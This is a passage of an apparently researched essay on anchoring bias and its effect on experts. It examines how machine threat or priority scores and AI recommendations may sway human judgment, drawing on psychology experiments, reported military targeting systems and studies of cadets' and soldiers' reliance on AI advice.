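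If an anchor changes only how people use a scale, a threat score out of 100 could change an operator's own score out of 100 without making him more likely to fire. In the Iowa doctors' answers, the anchor changed the estimated risk of embolism but not the treatment. But the Patriot officers changed both their identifications and their engagements when they received evidence in a different order, so a designer shouldn't assume that a threat score will affect only the operator's own score.

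### Larger quantities

Anchoring effects also grew with the size of the quantity people were judging in 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 people, which Lee and Morewedge report in *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects*. This held both for familiar quantities, such as the most people would pay for hotels and doughnuts, and for the number of dots in a picture.

Their explanation is that larger quantities are harder to judge exactly, so a wider range of answers seems plausible and an anchor has more room to shift the estimate. If someone finds anything from 30 to 50 plausible for a picture of 40 dots, and anything from 300 to 500 for one of 400, the same bias should move the second estimate by ten times as many dots.

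A computer's count of incoming drones should therefore shift an operator's estimate by more drones when the raid is large. A score from 0 to 100 doesn't grow with the size of the raid. But if Lee and Morewedge are right that uncertainty is what matters, the same score should have more influence when the sensor data are poor, because the operator will find a wider range of answers plausible. Apparently neither prediction has been tested in air defence. Giving the score more weight when other evidence is poor would be partly reasonable, unless the score comes from the same poor data.

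### Showing a score as 87.3, 87, "80 to 90" or "high"

The price experiments suggest how the form of a machine's threat score might change its pull as an anchor. But those prices came from human sellers and buyers, so predictions about machine scores should be tested separately.

If people adjust in finer steps from precise numbers, an operator who disagrees with the score should stay closer to 87.3 than to 87. If they treat precision as a sign of knowledge, the effect depends on why the operator thinks the decimal is there. A seller who asks for an odd sum usually chose it, whereas software may print a decimal only because nobody removed it. An operator who knows this should treat 87.3 and 87 alike. Experienced operators might distrust the decimal, as the estate agents seemed to distrust the cents, but this is doubtful because they have no human counterpart to judge. The metastudy suggests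 that any difference will be small. Apparently no one has tested these predictions with threat scores.

Rounding 87 to 90 also raises the anchor, so a test would have to separate the effect of precision from the effect of a higher score. Researchers could follow Mason and colleagues and show some operators 90, and others either 88.7 or 91.3 at random. Both groups would then see the same average score, so any difference in how far their judgments moved from it would be due to precision.

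Designers would lose little by dropping digits. Suppose a score is typically off by 10 points. If rounding errors are independent of the score's other errors, showing it in steps of *w* points makes the typical error

√(10² + *w*²/12).

If a score from 0 to 100 has a root-mean-square error of 10 points, rounding it to a whole number leaves the error at 10.0, and rounding to the nearest ten raises it only to 10.4. Replacing the score with one of three equal bands, such as "low", "medium" and "high", raises the error to about 13.9, so using a word instead of a number loses information.

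A display of "80 to 90" gives the operator two possible starting points. If people start from the nearest plausible anchor, an operator who would have said 60 on his own should start from 80. With an anchoring index of 0.3, he would answer 66, compared with about 68 after seeing a single score of 87. He might also give a range less weight because it looks less certain. Both effects would reduce the score's influence, which would help if he usually relied on it too much and hurt if he relied on it too little. This prediction, too, is apparently untested.

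A range can also mislead an operator, who may think the true value almost certainly lies between 80 and 90 when the designers have only rounded the score. If errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points, the true value would be within 5 points of a score of 85 only about 38 percent of the time.

Even without a number, the word "high" can give people a category to start from, and it makes a score just above the cut-off look very different from one just below. The red triangles probably had this effect on the veterinary radiologists, even though they could also see the AI's confidence in each finding.

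A word also leaves more room for expectations than a number does. The Association for Psychological Science gives Janiszewski and Uy's example of a doctor who tells a patient that the chance of success is "good" rather than 75 percent. An optimistic patient may take "good" to mean more than 75. By the same reasoning, a crew that expects an attack might take "high" to mean 95, even if the machine uses the word for anything above 70. Janiszewski and Uy offered their example as a possibility, and the prediction about crews is apparently untested.

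The clinical experiments don't show which form of score is best. The experiment with chest radiologists compared their judgments with and without an AI's probabilities. The physicians who saw a traffic light beside ChatGPT's recommendations also received information about its accuracy, so the benefit could have come from either. Researchers could compare the forms directly by giving different groups the same cases and scores, and varying only whether the score appeared as a decimal, a whole number, a range or a word.

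The range of corrections a control allows may also affect how far people adjust a score. In seven studies with 5,279 participants, *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* reports that people avoided adjustments that seemed extreme. In one study, they were less likely to adjust by at least 6 units when the maximum was 6 than when it was 15. An operator whose slider allows corrections of up to 10 points may therefore make smaller corrections than one whose slider allows 30, even when 10 would be enough. This is apparently untested for threat scores but would be easy to check in a simulator.

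## Whether expertise, incentives or warnings reduce anchoring

Changing how a number looks seems to alter its effect only a little, so an organization might instead hire experts, reward accuracy or warn people about anchoring. The broadest evidence on all three comes from *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis by Dan Schley and Evan Weingarten in *Management Science*. It covers 2,601 estimates of anchoring effects, of which 1,280 compare a high anchor with a low one. On average, the high-anchor and low-anchor groups differed by 0.825 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884). If answers follow a normal curve, about 80 percent of people who see the high anchor will answer above the average of those who see the low one.

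Schley and Weingarten found extensive publication bias, but the anchoring effect was still large after they corrected for it. They estimated that about 94 percent of the variation between results came from real differences between studies rather than chance, so the average effect is a poor guide to any particular situation. Anchoring was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number, when people saw it only in passing, and when it measured a different dimension from the answer. The same was true in studies that paid people for accuracy or tried to reduce the bias.

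A meta-analysis can't show that any of these features caused the weaker effects, because studies that share one feature often share others. The preregistered experiment in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* is better evidence on causes because it varied many of the features directly. It confirmed that anchors have weaker effects when they give less information about the answer and that debiasing attempts reduce anchoring, but it found little or no effect of incentives.

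The study in which junior lawyers threw loaded dice before sentencing a shoplifter had 52 participants and found an effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, or three months. The confidence interval that Bystranowski and colleagues give for it, converted to standard deviations, runs from about 0.2 to 1.4, so the data fit anything from a slight effect to a very large one. Random numbers usually have less effect than other anchors, so the true effect of the dice is probably smaller than three months. The study is still good evidence that a random number can influence a lawyer's sentence, but poor evidence of the size of that influence.

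### Estate agents and students

The classic comparison of professionals with amateurs is *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate* (1987), by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale. They had estate agents and students look at a house for sale and estimate its value. All participants received the same information about the house except for the listing price, which the researchers varied between groups. Both agents and students gave higher values when the listing price was higher, and the agents were less willing to admit that it had influenced them.

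A listing price is an informative anchor, so some of this movement was reasonable. But the agents should have moved less than the students. Suppose an agent's own valuation is typically off by $20,000, a student's by $60,000 and a listing price by $30,000. If the errors are independent, the weights that the listing price deserves are

agent: 20² / (20² + 30²) ≈ 0.31, and student: 60² / (60² + 30²) = 0.80.

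If agents and students have similar anchoring indexes, either the agents rely too much on the listing price or the valuations they would make without it are not much better than the students'. The second is plausible because agents may be skilled mostly at selling houses rather than valuing them.

### Lawyers and laypeople

In the legal studies, Bystranowski and colleagues expected professionals to anchor less than laypeople, since lawyers have practice in ignoring irrelevant information and know of earlier cases that could serve as better anchors. The effect was slightly smaller for professionals. In studies with a no-anchor control group, it was 0.49 standard deviations for professionals and 0.64 for laypeople. In studies that compared high with low anchors, it was 0.84 for professionals and 0.94 for laypeople. Chance could easily explain either difference. An earlier meta-analysis of negotiation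 experiments, by Dan Orr and Chris Guthrie, also found a somewhat smaller effect among professionals, but the difference wasn't statistically reliable.

These comparisons are rough because few studies tested professionals and laypeople on the same case, so the two sets of studies also differ in their cases and anchors. Bystranowski and colleagues also had to count law students as professionals. The results suggest that legal training gives slight protection at best. Both groups' figures are probably too high, because correcting for publication bias reduced the overall effect from 0.58 to 0.40 in studies with a control group and from 0.91 to 0.62 in the others.

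One study that did give both groups the same case is a 2009 experiment by Englich and Soder, which Bystranowski and colleagues cite. It used the shoplifting file with 163 people, who were either junior lawyers or students of other subjects. First they spent about ten minutes describing a happy or a sad event in their own lives. They then read that the prosecutor wanted three or nine months on probation, and that the defence wanted one month. These are the differences between the average sentences after the high and the low demand:

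| | Sad mood | Happy mood |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 3.1 months | 0.3 months |
| Junior lawyers | 2.6 months | 3.2 months |

The lawyers moved toward the demand in either mood, but the students did so only when sad. Englich and Soder think sadness makes people without expertise consider the anchor more thoroughly, so they think of more facts that support it, while experts consider it equally thoroughly in any mood.

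The result about mood needs more support. Each group had only about 20 people, and the difference between mood's effects on students and lawyers was barely statistically significant, both here and in a second experiment. The evidence about expertise is clearer, since the anchor moved the lawyers' sentences at least as far as the students' on average. The lawyers were also more certain of their sentences, with an average rating of 6.4 out of 9 compared with 4.8 for the students.

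### Knowing the quantity

Only knowledge of the quantity being estimated, not professional status, seems likely to protect people from anchoring. Lawyers know the penal code, but judges who read the same file can disagree by years about the sentence, so no one has a well-established figure to compare with the anchor. An estate agent may know a neighbourhood without knowing the value of a particular house there. But someone who has paid rent in a city for five years knows roughly what a room there costs, whatever their job.

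Andrew Smith, Paul Windschitl and Kathryn Bruchmann reported in *Knowledge Matters* (2013) that people who know more about a subject anchor less when they estimate quantities related to it. The preregistered experiment in *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* likewise found less anchoring among people who rated their own knowledge higher. But the experiment did not assign knowledge at random, so these people may have differed from the other participants in other ways.

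Englich and Soder's second experiment is less encouraging. They asked some students for the height of the Brandenburg Gate and others for the average rent of a student apartment at their own university. The anchors came from a calibration group's answers, so the two questions are comparable. The anchoring index was about 0.4 for the gate and 0.33 for the rent. With 111 people divided among eight groups, this difference is too small to show that knowledge helped, but the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit. Students also may not know the average rent very well.

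Smith and Kida's (1991) review of auditing research found that biases often shrink on familiar tasks, and in mammography, very experienced radiologists were better at rejecting wrong suggestions. Both results fit the idea that knowledge protects people in the area where they have it. The radiologists also had the image in front of them and knew what to look for. An expert estimating a sentence or a price has less to check.

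Researchers disagree about whether expertise reduces anchoring. *A Guide to the Literature on Anchoring*, a review article, describes the effect as resistant to expertise, while *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis, lists knowledge among the things that reduce it. Both could be right if many of the experts in these studies knew little about the particular number they had to estimate.

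Anchoring is also different from inaccuracy. Suppose a house worth $300,000 is listed at either $280,000 or $320,000. Agents' estimates average $295,000 with the lower listing price and $305,000 with the higher one, while students' average $245,000 and $255,000. The agents are far more accurate, but the anchoring index is 0.25 for both groups. So a good record of accuracy doesn't show that someone is free of anchoring, and feeling certain is even weaker evidence.

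### Large rewards

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether people would avoid anchoring and other errors if enough money depended on it. They recruited 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where a research budget could pay for very large rewards. Each student worked on one kind of problem without a reward, then on a different kind for a randomly assigned bonus of up to either 130 shillings ($1.30) or 13,000 shillings ($130). Half of the students spent no more than 10,000 to 12,000 shillings a month, so the large bonus was worth more than a month's income to a typical participant.

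The students took about 40 percent longer to answer when offered the large bonus, whereas the ordinary bonus hardly changed how long they took. But the extra effort rarely improved their answers. Of the six tasks, one of which tested anchoring, the large bonus reliably improved performance only on a set of questions with tempting wrong answers. The students seem to have sensed this, since they were about equally confident whatever the reward. The 68 researchers and students of economics who made predictions about the results had expected the ordinary bonus to improve performance by about 25 percent over no bonus, and the large bonus to improve it by another 25 percent over the ordinary one.

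The experiment doesn't rule out every benefit, since the confidence intervals allowed improvements of 3 to 18 percentage points, depending on the task. But its results make it hard to attribute anchoring mainly to laziness. The doctors in Iowa who expected a patient group to review their answers were no less anchored either.

Li, Maniadis and Sedikides also found no discernible effect of financial incentives across 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell goods, in *Anchoring in Economics*. Schley and Weingarten's meta-analysis found smaller anchoring effects in studies with incentives, but other features of those studies could explain the difference. For example, economists usually pay for accurate answers, but they also often use plainly random anchors, such as digits from a participant's social security number, and Li and colleagues found that random anchors had smaller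 effects. The evidence that incentives themselves reduce anchoring is therefore weak.

One limit of all these experiments is that participants are offered the reward only a few minutes before the question, so it can make them think longer but not learn more about the subject. A career in which mistakes have serious consequences might lead people to learn more, although the judges' and auditors' results suggest that it doesn't always.

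### When effort helps

In *When Effortful Thinking Influences Judgmental Anchoring* (2005), the psychologists Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich compared anchors that people supply themselves, such as the freezing point of water when estimating that of vodka, with anchors that an experimenter provides. Incentives and warnings increased adjustment from the self-supplied anchors but not from the provided ones. Epley and Gilovich concluded that people deliberately adjust from a starting point they know is wrong, and that an experimenter's number influences them in some other way that effort doesn't affect.

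Joseph Simmons, Robyn LeBoeuf and Leif Nelson disagreed in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (2010), arguing that people adjust from provided anchors too, but often don't know in which direction to go. Someone who estimates the freezing point of vodka by starting at 0°C knows that the answer is lower, but someone asked to compare a river's length with 3,000 km may have no idea whether it is longer or shorter. When Simmons and colleagues made the direction clear, people motivated to be accurate adjusted further from provided anchors.

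The difference between the two views matters because averages can hide effort. Suppose ten people start from 3,000 km and a reward makes each of them adjust by another 200 km. If six go down and four go up, the average falls by only

(6 × 200 − 4 × 200) / 10 = 40 km.

If all ten people knew that the river was shorter than 3,000 km, their average estimate would fall by 200 km. On this view, incentives fail in most experiments because the extra effort moves some estimates up and others down, so incentives should work if people are told which way to adjust.

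Later tests have not supported either position. In three replications of well-known studies of this distinction, with 657 people, Röseler and colleagues (2024) found that neither a warning nor a distracting mental task changed the size of the anchoring effect, whether the anchor was provided or self-supplied. How much people enjoyed effortful thinking made no difference either. *Does ego depletion reduce judgment adjustment for both internally and externally generated anchors?* reports a preregistered study in which people who had become inclined to avoid mental effort showed no stronger anchoring with either kind of anchor. In *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, telling people which direction to adjust had little or no effect, contrary to what Simmons and colleagues would expect.

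That experiment found that people anchored more when they had to do something else at the same time, which conflicts with the three replications. It may have detected a modest effect that they missed, since it was larger than all three combined, or its distracting task may have been more demanding. Either way, effort alone probably makes only a small difference. A rested operator will still anchor, though perhaps somewhat less than an overloaded one.

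### Warnings

Timothy Wilson and colleagues tested warnings and incentives in *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996). They told some participants that a number they had just seen might influence their answers and asked them not to let it. They offered others a chance to win a prize for accuracy. Both groups still anchored on the number.

A warning probably fails because people can't observe the effect they are being asked to undo. To correct for an anchor, an auditor would need to know what she would have estimated without it. If she believes that the client's figure has moved her estimate by $1 million when it has really moved it by $3 million, she will correct by too little. If the figure hasn't moved her estimate at all, her correction will introduce an error. People's reports of what influenced them are not much help. Most of the lawyers who threw dice called the number irrelevant to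 their sentences, and the estate agents tended to deny relying on the listing price.

A more specific warning might work better. If an operator learned, for example, that a system's scores run about 10 points too high for climbing aircraft, she could subtract about 10 points for those aircraft. But that is information about the anchor, and it would help her even if she had never heard of anchoring.

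### Reasons against the anchor

Asking people for reasons against the anchor, which researchers call considering the opposite, has better support than a warning. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer took a used car to car experts, mentioned a high or a low price, and asked what the car was worth. They first asked some of the experts for reasons against the price they had mentioned. The anchor influenced these experts less, but it still influenced them.

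The experts took part at their workplaces and judged an object they could inspect, which makes the study more relevant to professional work than a general-knowledge quiz. It is also further evidence that experts anchor, since the suggested price influenced those who weren't asked for reasons.

Mussweiler and colleagues based the remedy on the selective accessibility theory. If a high price brings to mind a car's new tyres and clean interior, asking what speaks against the price should bring to mind the rust. The theory has since failed several direct tests, but the remedy doesn't depend on it. An expert who looks for rust may find some and lower his estimate. He may also lower it because the question suggests that something is wrong with the price. An experiment could separate these explanations by asking some experts for reasons against the price and telling others only that a colleague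 doubted it.

The debiasing tested in the preregistered metastudy reduced the anchoring effect, which supports debiasing in general. But "debiasing" covers many methods, so this doesn't show that considering the opposite works better than the others.

Considering the opposite could also do harm when the anchor is good. If the client's figure or a machine's score deserves 50 percent of the weight and a professional gives it only 30 percent, routinely listing reasons against it will make her estimates worse. The chest radiologists who gave the AI too little weight would probably have done worse on average if they had always looked for its mistakes. Asking for reasons on both sides would favour neither direction, but it might reduce anchoring less.

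A second number might also reduce anchoring by giving people another starting point, but the evidence from legal studies is mixed. Among studies with a control group, Bystranowski and colleagues found that an anchor had less effect when the other side had also named a figure (0.40 standard deviations compared with 0.63). Among studies that compared high with low anchors, the effect was larger when there was a counteroffer (1.18 compared with 0.84), though that difference could easily be due to chance. Few of the studies included a counteroffer, so it remains unclear whether one helps.

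### Screening people for susceptibility

If training people is difficult, an employer might want to select those who anchor least. This requires a test on which the same people do well each time. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, checked whether such a test exists, using 41 studies in which 9,825 people had each answered at least two anchoring questions. They scored how close each person's answer to each question was to the anchor, using four scoring methods because researchers disagree about which is best.

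The average correlation between one question and another was only about 0.13. Someone who stays close to the anchor when estimating the length of a river is therefore hardly more likely than anyone else to stay close to it when estimating the speed of a cat. The standard formula for the reliability of a test with *k* questions and an average correlation *r* between them is

reliability = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*).

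With six questions, the typical number in these studies, and *r* = 0.13, reliability is about 0.47. A test would need about 16 questions to reach 0.7, a common minimum for research, and about 60 to reach 0.9, which would be better for decisions about people's jobs.

Longer tests might not solve the problem, because a reliable test can measure the wrong thing. Some of the studies had high correlations between questions, but in most of these the score mainly reflected whether people tended to give large numbers. If every anchor in a test is too high, someone who always guesses high will stay close to all of them and look susceptible, even if the anchors have no influence on her. For this reason, Röseler, Weber and colleagues recommend giving each person both high and low anchors, but they don't think this is enough.

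There may be no stable trait to measure, because anchors could affect everyone about equally or a person's susceptibility could change from one moment to the next. The analysis was exploratory, and none of the studies it could use had expert participants, so it doesn't rule out stable differences among professionals working in their own field. But nobody has shown that such differences exist, and an employer who screened candidates with an anchoring quiz would mostly be rejecting them at random.

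Researchers can measure how far people revise their own estimate after seeing someone else's more reliably than they can measure susceptibility to anchoring, because the share of the distance people move is fairly consistent from question to question. Röseler, Weber and colleagues don't count this as susceptibility to anchoring, because someone who moves only a little may be anchored on her own first estimate. But an employer could use the method to check whether an operator gives a machine's score much more or much less weight than its record justifies. Testing how well the operator judges cases without a score would also be useful, since subject knowledge is the personal quality with the best evidence of protecting against anchoring.

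## Commanders shown a threat or priority score

The weight an operator gives a machine's score matters most when the score helps decide whom or what to attack. Several armies now use decision-support systems for targeting, but much of the public information about them comes from unnamed officials or from the militaries and their suppliers.

### What the systems reportedly show

The most specific report of a score concerns Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, citing Israeli intelligence officers, that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. According to Fortune (2024), the score depended on how many characteristics a person shared with known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Longreads (2024) reproduces one officer's claim that he usually spent about 20 seconds on each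 person Lavender marked, just to make sure the target was male. This check would miss any man the system had marked by mistake. Officers reportedly knew the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases.

The Israeli military says that its officers treat such data only as advice and that people make the key decisions (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2024). It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence (Rohit Kumar Sharma, *Journal of Defence Studies*). Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think reports that decisions took seconds were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by the Washington Post, they say that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels its commanders had chosen to accept. The evidence for the score itself therefore comes from anonymous officers' accounts, and how people used it is disputed.

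Even if Abraham's account is right, it may not describe anchoring. He reported that the army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without checking them thoroughly, and an officer can follow such a policy without believing the lists are accurate.

The American Maven Smart System is better documented. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, draws on public demonstrations and on unpublished documents from Palantir, which supplies the software. Computer-vision models put yellow boxes around possible targets in satellite or drone video, and human analysts are responsible for checking the labels. An algorithm then ranks the aircraft or weapons that could carry out a strike.

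The evidence that Maven also ranks the targets is weaker. Oninvest's *Anthropic's AI played a key role in U.S. strikes on Iran* summarizes a Washington Post story in which two unnamed sources said Maven had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran and prioritized them by importance. Other outlets repeated the story, including The News International in *Anthropic's AI tool Claude central to US campaign in Iran* (2026), but their reports are not independent confirmation. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* also describes ranking by strategic importance. Defense One (2026) warns that the usual account misdescribes the role of Claude, the Anthropic chatbot used within Maven.

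There is good evidence that Maven labels possible targets and weaker evidence that it ranks them. There appears to be no public evidence that it shows commanders a numerical threat score, but a ranking can still work as a priority score. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists "priority for engagement" among the things a decision-support system could report to an officer who plans artillery and missile fire.

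Commanders may also see a machine's estimate of the harm a strike would do. Two people told reporters that Israeli software estimates how many civilians a strike might affect, according to the NZ Herald. A commander who anchored on an estimate that was too low could approve an unlawful strike even if she judged the target correctly.

### The argument for concern

The evidence from other professions suggests an argument about these systems:

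1. Experts' judgments move toward numbers they have seen, including numbers that carry little information.
2. A commander sees the machine's score before she judges the target.
3. Commanders resemble the experts in the anchoring experiments.
4. Therefore, the score moves a commander's lethal judgments more than its information warrants.

The conclusion doesn't follow even if all three premises are true. A threat score is an informative anchor, so a commander should move her estimate toward it. The argument also needs the premise that she moves it too far, and far enough to cross the level at which she would fire.

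The claim that experts anchor is the best supported, but researchers made up most of the anchors in the experiments behind it. The closest published test of a machine's number as an anchor may be *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which examined how pathology experts' assessments changed when they saw an AI's recommendation. The experts gave the AI's figure about half the weight, slightly less than they gave their own initial assessment. If an expert would have answered 30 alone and the AI's figure was 50, she would have answered about 40 after seeing it.

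The experts moved toward the AI's figure whether it would have improved their answer or made it worse. Sensible experts would do this too, because they can't know in advance which recommendations are wrong. The question is whether they were right to give the AI half of the weight. Experts don't always give a machine too much weight, as the chest radiologists gave an AI too little. The pathology experts also seemed to anchor more under time pressure, which would matter in air defence, although the preregistered studies of Röseler and colleagues found no effect of time pressure on anchoring.

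### Whether the score comes first

Targeting software often sorts options before any person sees them, and Talbert (2026) argues in *The Triage Trap* that AI can determine which ones reach a commander at all. If software ranks 300 possible targets and the commander has time to consider 50, she will never judge the other 250 unless someone on her staff brings them to her. This problem is serious but distinct from anchoring. Asking her to record an estimate before seeing each score wouldn't solve it, but showing her some of the omitted targets might.

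An air-defence commander is less likely to see the score first, because she may already have watched the track for several minutes and heard her crew's opinion of it. But if the crew saw the score earlier, she could anchor on their recommendation without seeing the number herself. The task force commander who agreed that the Vincennes could fire had likewise heard from the ship that the aircraft was an F-14.

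When the score arrives late, the commander may have already taken account of the evidence behind it.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose that 10 of every 100 tracks approaching a ship are hostile, and that the software flags 90 percent of hostile tracks and 20 percent of harmless ones. It will flag 9 of the 10 hostile tracks and 18 of the 90 harmless ones. The probability that a flagged track is hostile is therefore

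0.10 × 0.90 / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 0.09 / 0.27 ≈ 33%.

A commander who knows only that 10 percent of tracks are hostile should raise her estimate of the chance that a track is hostile from 10 to 33 percent when the software flags it. Raising it to 90 percent because the software catches 90 percent of threats would be a serious error, since most of the tracks it flags are harmless.

Now suppose that she has already studied the radar display, and that the aircraft's speed and course have taken her from 10 to 33 percent. If the software used only the same radar data, its flag tells her nothing new and she should stay at 33. If she treats it as a separate report, she will update again:

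0.33 × 0.90 / (0.33 × 0.90 + 0.67 × 0.20) ≈ 69%.

If she would fire at anything above 50 percent, counting the radar evidence twice is enough to change her decision. As in the chest radiologist's example, giving the flag only half the weight of a separate report would not prevent this, since she would still reach about 51 percent.

The same mistake can make her miss an attack. One in 73 unflagged tracks is hostile, but if she counted the absence of a flag twice, she would think the chance was about 1 in 577 and might ignore an attacker whose radar track looked ordinary.

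A real score would probably combine evidence the commander had seen with evidence she hadn't, such as an intercepted radio signal. In the example, the right answer after a flag would then usually be between 33 and 69 percent, but she couldn't work it out without knowing what had gone into the score. This error doesn't require a general tendency to move toward numbers, but an experiment that measured only how far commanders moved toward a score couldn't distinguish the error from anchoring.

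### West Point cadets

Commanders may differ from the experts in earlier experiments in their training and responsibilities, and most of the evidence comes from people who are not yet commanders. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. The cadets had 10 or 7 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They then received an identification supposedly from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether this advice was right.

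They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. These people were 25 or younger and had attended university. The results below come from the easier trials with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against a guide:

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, predicted share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
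| Rejected right advice, as a share of all trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the public to follow the AI's wrong advice. The last row probably overstates algorithm aversion, which looks strong in both groups. Kahn and colleagues counted people as following advice only if they switched to it, and the number of trials suggests that they included cases in which right advice matched the first answer. A cadet who identified an aircraft correctly, got the same answer from the AI and kept hers would then count as rejecting right advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer.

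The researchers can't show that military training caused the gap, because the cadets also differed from the public in other ways. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice trials right, against 52 percent for the public, and they knew more about AI. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for these differences. But fewer than half of the cadets who received the invitation completed the survey, and they did so three years after the public, when AI was more familiar.

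### Israeli military personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments in a more realistic setting, with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The experiments used a close replica of a real targeting system, according to the abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *AI for Military Support* (2026).

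In a study described in Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, especially if the strike would do a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The researchers found no automation bias, though Shereshevsky cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

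This is good evidence against the assumption that soldiers approve whatever a machine recommends, but it only compares responses to AI advice with responses to human advice. Suppose that 40 percent of officers would approve a strike after reading the raw intelligence, 60 percent after an AI recommended it and 70 percent after a human analyst did. The researchers would find algorithm aversion even though the AI had raised approvals by 20 percentage points. To measure that increase, they would need a group that saw the intelligence without any recommendation. Trusting the AI less is also a mistake only if its information is at least as reliable as the analyst's.

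### Overtrust in a random robot

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found the opposite in a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked with an enemy or a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants said which it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, though they didn't know it was random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

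When the robot disagreed with them, participants reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time in a laboratory experiment with 135 people and 67.3 percent of the time in an online experiment with 423. Their accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 percent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 percent online when the robot disagreed. They reversed their decisions about whether to fire about as often as their identifications. Online, a plain text box was nearly as persuasive as a talking humanoid robot, with reversals in 65.1 percent of disagreements compared with 67.9 percent.

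Following the robot would have been sensible if it had been more accurate than the participants. Online participants rated it as more capable than themselves, and nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn otherwise. They were wrong to trust it without good reason to believe it was accurate, and a commander who has never seen a system's test results could make the same mistake.

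The cadets may have followed wrong advice much less often partly because they could check it. They could compare an aircraft with the guide, while Holbrook's participants had to remember a symbol they had seen for 650 milliseconds. A commander often can't check a score built from many sensors as easily as the cadets could check their advice, so in this respect she is closer to Holbrook's participants. But those participants were students and members of the public, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task doesn't resemble real military identification.

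### Cadets and moral advice

Military training didn't prevent many US cadets from changing a moral choice after an assistant advised them to. *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025) had 62 cadets work with either a robot or a human assistant for three months, then choose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After the assistant advised them to minimize total deaths, which meant sacrificing civilians, 30 changed their answer. When the assistant later gave the opposite advice, 28 of those 30 changed again.

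About half the cadets changed their answer after the first advice, whether it came from the robot (20 of 41) or the human (10 of 21), but the groups were too small to rule out a large difference. No group answered repeatedly without advice, so some changes may reflect ordinary inconsistency. The dilemma also has no agreed right answer, so the study can't show that the cadets gave the advice too much weight.

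### Does any of this test a score as an anchor?

None of these four studies can show what officers would conclude if a score came first, or whether a score of 80 would shift their judgment more than a score of 60. The cadets at West Point, Holbrook's participants and Tossell and colleagues' cadets all gave an answer before they received advice, and the advice was a label or a recommendation, not a number. The Israeli study compared an AI with human analysts. The Patriot experiments used the right kind of officer, but they varied the order of the evidence, not a machine's score.

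A direct test would give officers the same simulated track, show a random half the software's flag and tell the rest that the software had not flagged it. Everyone would estimate the probability that the track was hostile. With the error rates in the earlier example and no other evidence, the two groups' averages should be 33 and 1.4 percent. A gap of much more than 32 points would show that the flag moved officers too far, and a smaller gap would show that it moved them too little. If all the officers had already taken full account of the radar data behind the flag, there should be no gap. A third group without any software would be the control. A military laboratory may have run a test like this without publishing it.

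### Recording an estimate before the score

A commander could record her own estimate before she sees the score, the same remedy that helped auditors find an error in a client's accounts. The military studies give little reason to expect this to be enough. Most of Holbrook's participants abandoned their recorded answer when the robot disagreed, and about half of Tossell's cadets changed theirs. But the West Point cadets seldom switched, and the veterinary radiologists who diagnosed first almost never did, even when the AI was probably right. None of the military studies compared people who recorded an answer first with people who didn't, so the effect of recording is unknown.

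An army could still use estimates recorded in exercises to check whether its officers give the scores too much or too little weight, and train them to correct whichever error they make.

There may not be time to record estimates in combat. CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran. One person recording an estimate for each target would have had less than 90 seconds per target, though planners had presumably prepared many of the targets in advance. Commanders could limit the procedure to strikes that might kill civilians, or to a random sample of strikes.

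Holbrook and colleagues propose making people deliberate before they see the AI's advice, or showing the advice only to those who ask for it. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overreliance on AI, but the task was planning healthy meals.

### Disclosing what the score is built on

Some indirect evidence supports telling commanders more about a score. The West Point cadets switched their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when told that the source had been extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when told that it was still in testing. The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. The Israeli participants accepted the AI's information as readily as a human's once it came with more detail.

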